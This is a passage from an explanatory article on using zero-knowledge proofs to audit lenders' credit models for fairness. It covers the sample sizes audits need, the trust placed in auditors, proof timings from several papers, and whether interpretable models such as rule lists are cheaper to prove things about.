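where *n* is the size of the sample. The same limit applies to the chance that a model passes when its true error is above 5% + 2*δ*. With 10,000 people and a margin of 2 points, both chances are below 1 in 1,000. The auditor can then be confident that a model which passes is wrong about no more than 9% of the population. To bring that down to 7%, it would need 40,000 people.

Measuring a fairness gap takes more people, because the auditor has to estimate a rate for each group. By the same formula, 10,000 people from each group would be enough to estimate the demographic parity gap to within about 4 points. Getting within one point would take about 160,000 from each group. A less conservative formula would give smaller numbers, but a lender that wants to prove its gap is below two points will still need a large sample.

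The auditor can't reuse the sample once the lender has seen it. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits which reuse test data or rely on public datasets are unlikely to be secure, so each audit needs new people. Someone has to find them, record their groups and, for equal opportunity, learn whether they repaid. The remedy therefore still requires a trusted party. Although the auditor never sees the model, the lender and the applicants both have to trust the auditor to draw the sample fairly and not reveal it early.

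OATH and FairProof were among the three schemes that Luck and colleagues did not find vulnerable in their 2026 analysis. Both check decisions about real clients, whom the lender can't choose in advance. Franzese co-wrote both *OATH* and the 2026 analysis, so the analysis isn't an outside assessment of OATH. Even these two systems give guarantees only for the people they have checked.

### Are readable models cheaper to prove things about?

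Proving things about most readable models takes less computation because the models are small. Zhang and Dong timed the direct method, in which the owner proves every prediction on a dataset and then the gap that results. For 45,222 census records, this took 5.4 seconds on a laptop with a logistic regression and 40 seconds with a three-layer neural network. A lender with a logistic regression can therefore prove the actual gap on its records in a few seconds and doesn't need FairZK's loose limit. The proof for the regression was large, at 168 megabytes, but took only 0.3 seconds to check.

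The time saved comes from the model's small size, not its readability. In OATH, the later audit takes about 0.005 seconds per decision for a logistic regression and 0.006 for an opaque network with 130 parameters. Most of that time is spent matching records to the ones applicants sealed, which is the same work for either model. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the estimated time rises to 9.7 seconds per decision.

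None of these papers reports how long a proof takes for a rule list. It should be quick, because applying the list takes only a few comparisons. A rule list is also a decision tree with one long branch, and Luck and colleagues describe an existing proof system for decision tree predictions. Proofs for an additive model might be nearly as quick, since they could use a lookup table for each curve, much as Zhang and Dong do for the curved functions inside neural networks.

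A lender can cut the work further by publishing the model. Luck and colleagues note that proofs about open models don't need to hide the weights, so the lender can use a kind of proof that takes less computation and skip the commitment. Applicants can also work out their own decisions from a public rule list, so they don't need a proof of each one. The lender then needs cryptography only to prove the groups' approval rates without revealing anyone's records. This could be useful in the European Union, where the amended AI Act seems to stop lenders from giving outside auditors data on applicants' ethnicity. A lender could prove the gap in approval rates without handing the data over, if regulators accept that sealed records don't count as access.

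Sealing a short rule list may not keep it secret for long, because the decisions give information about the rules even though a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about them. Someone who could submit a few hundred made-up applications to a three-rule list, changing one detail at a time, could probably reconstruct it.
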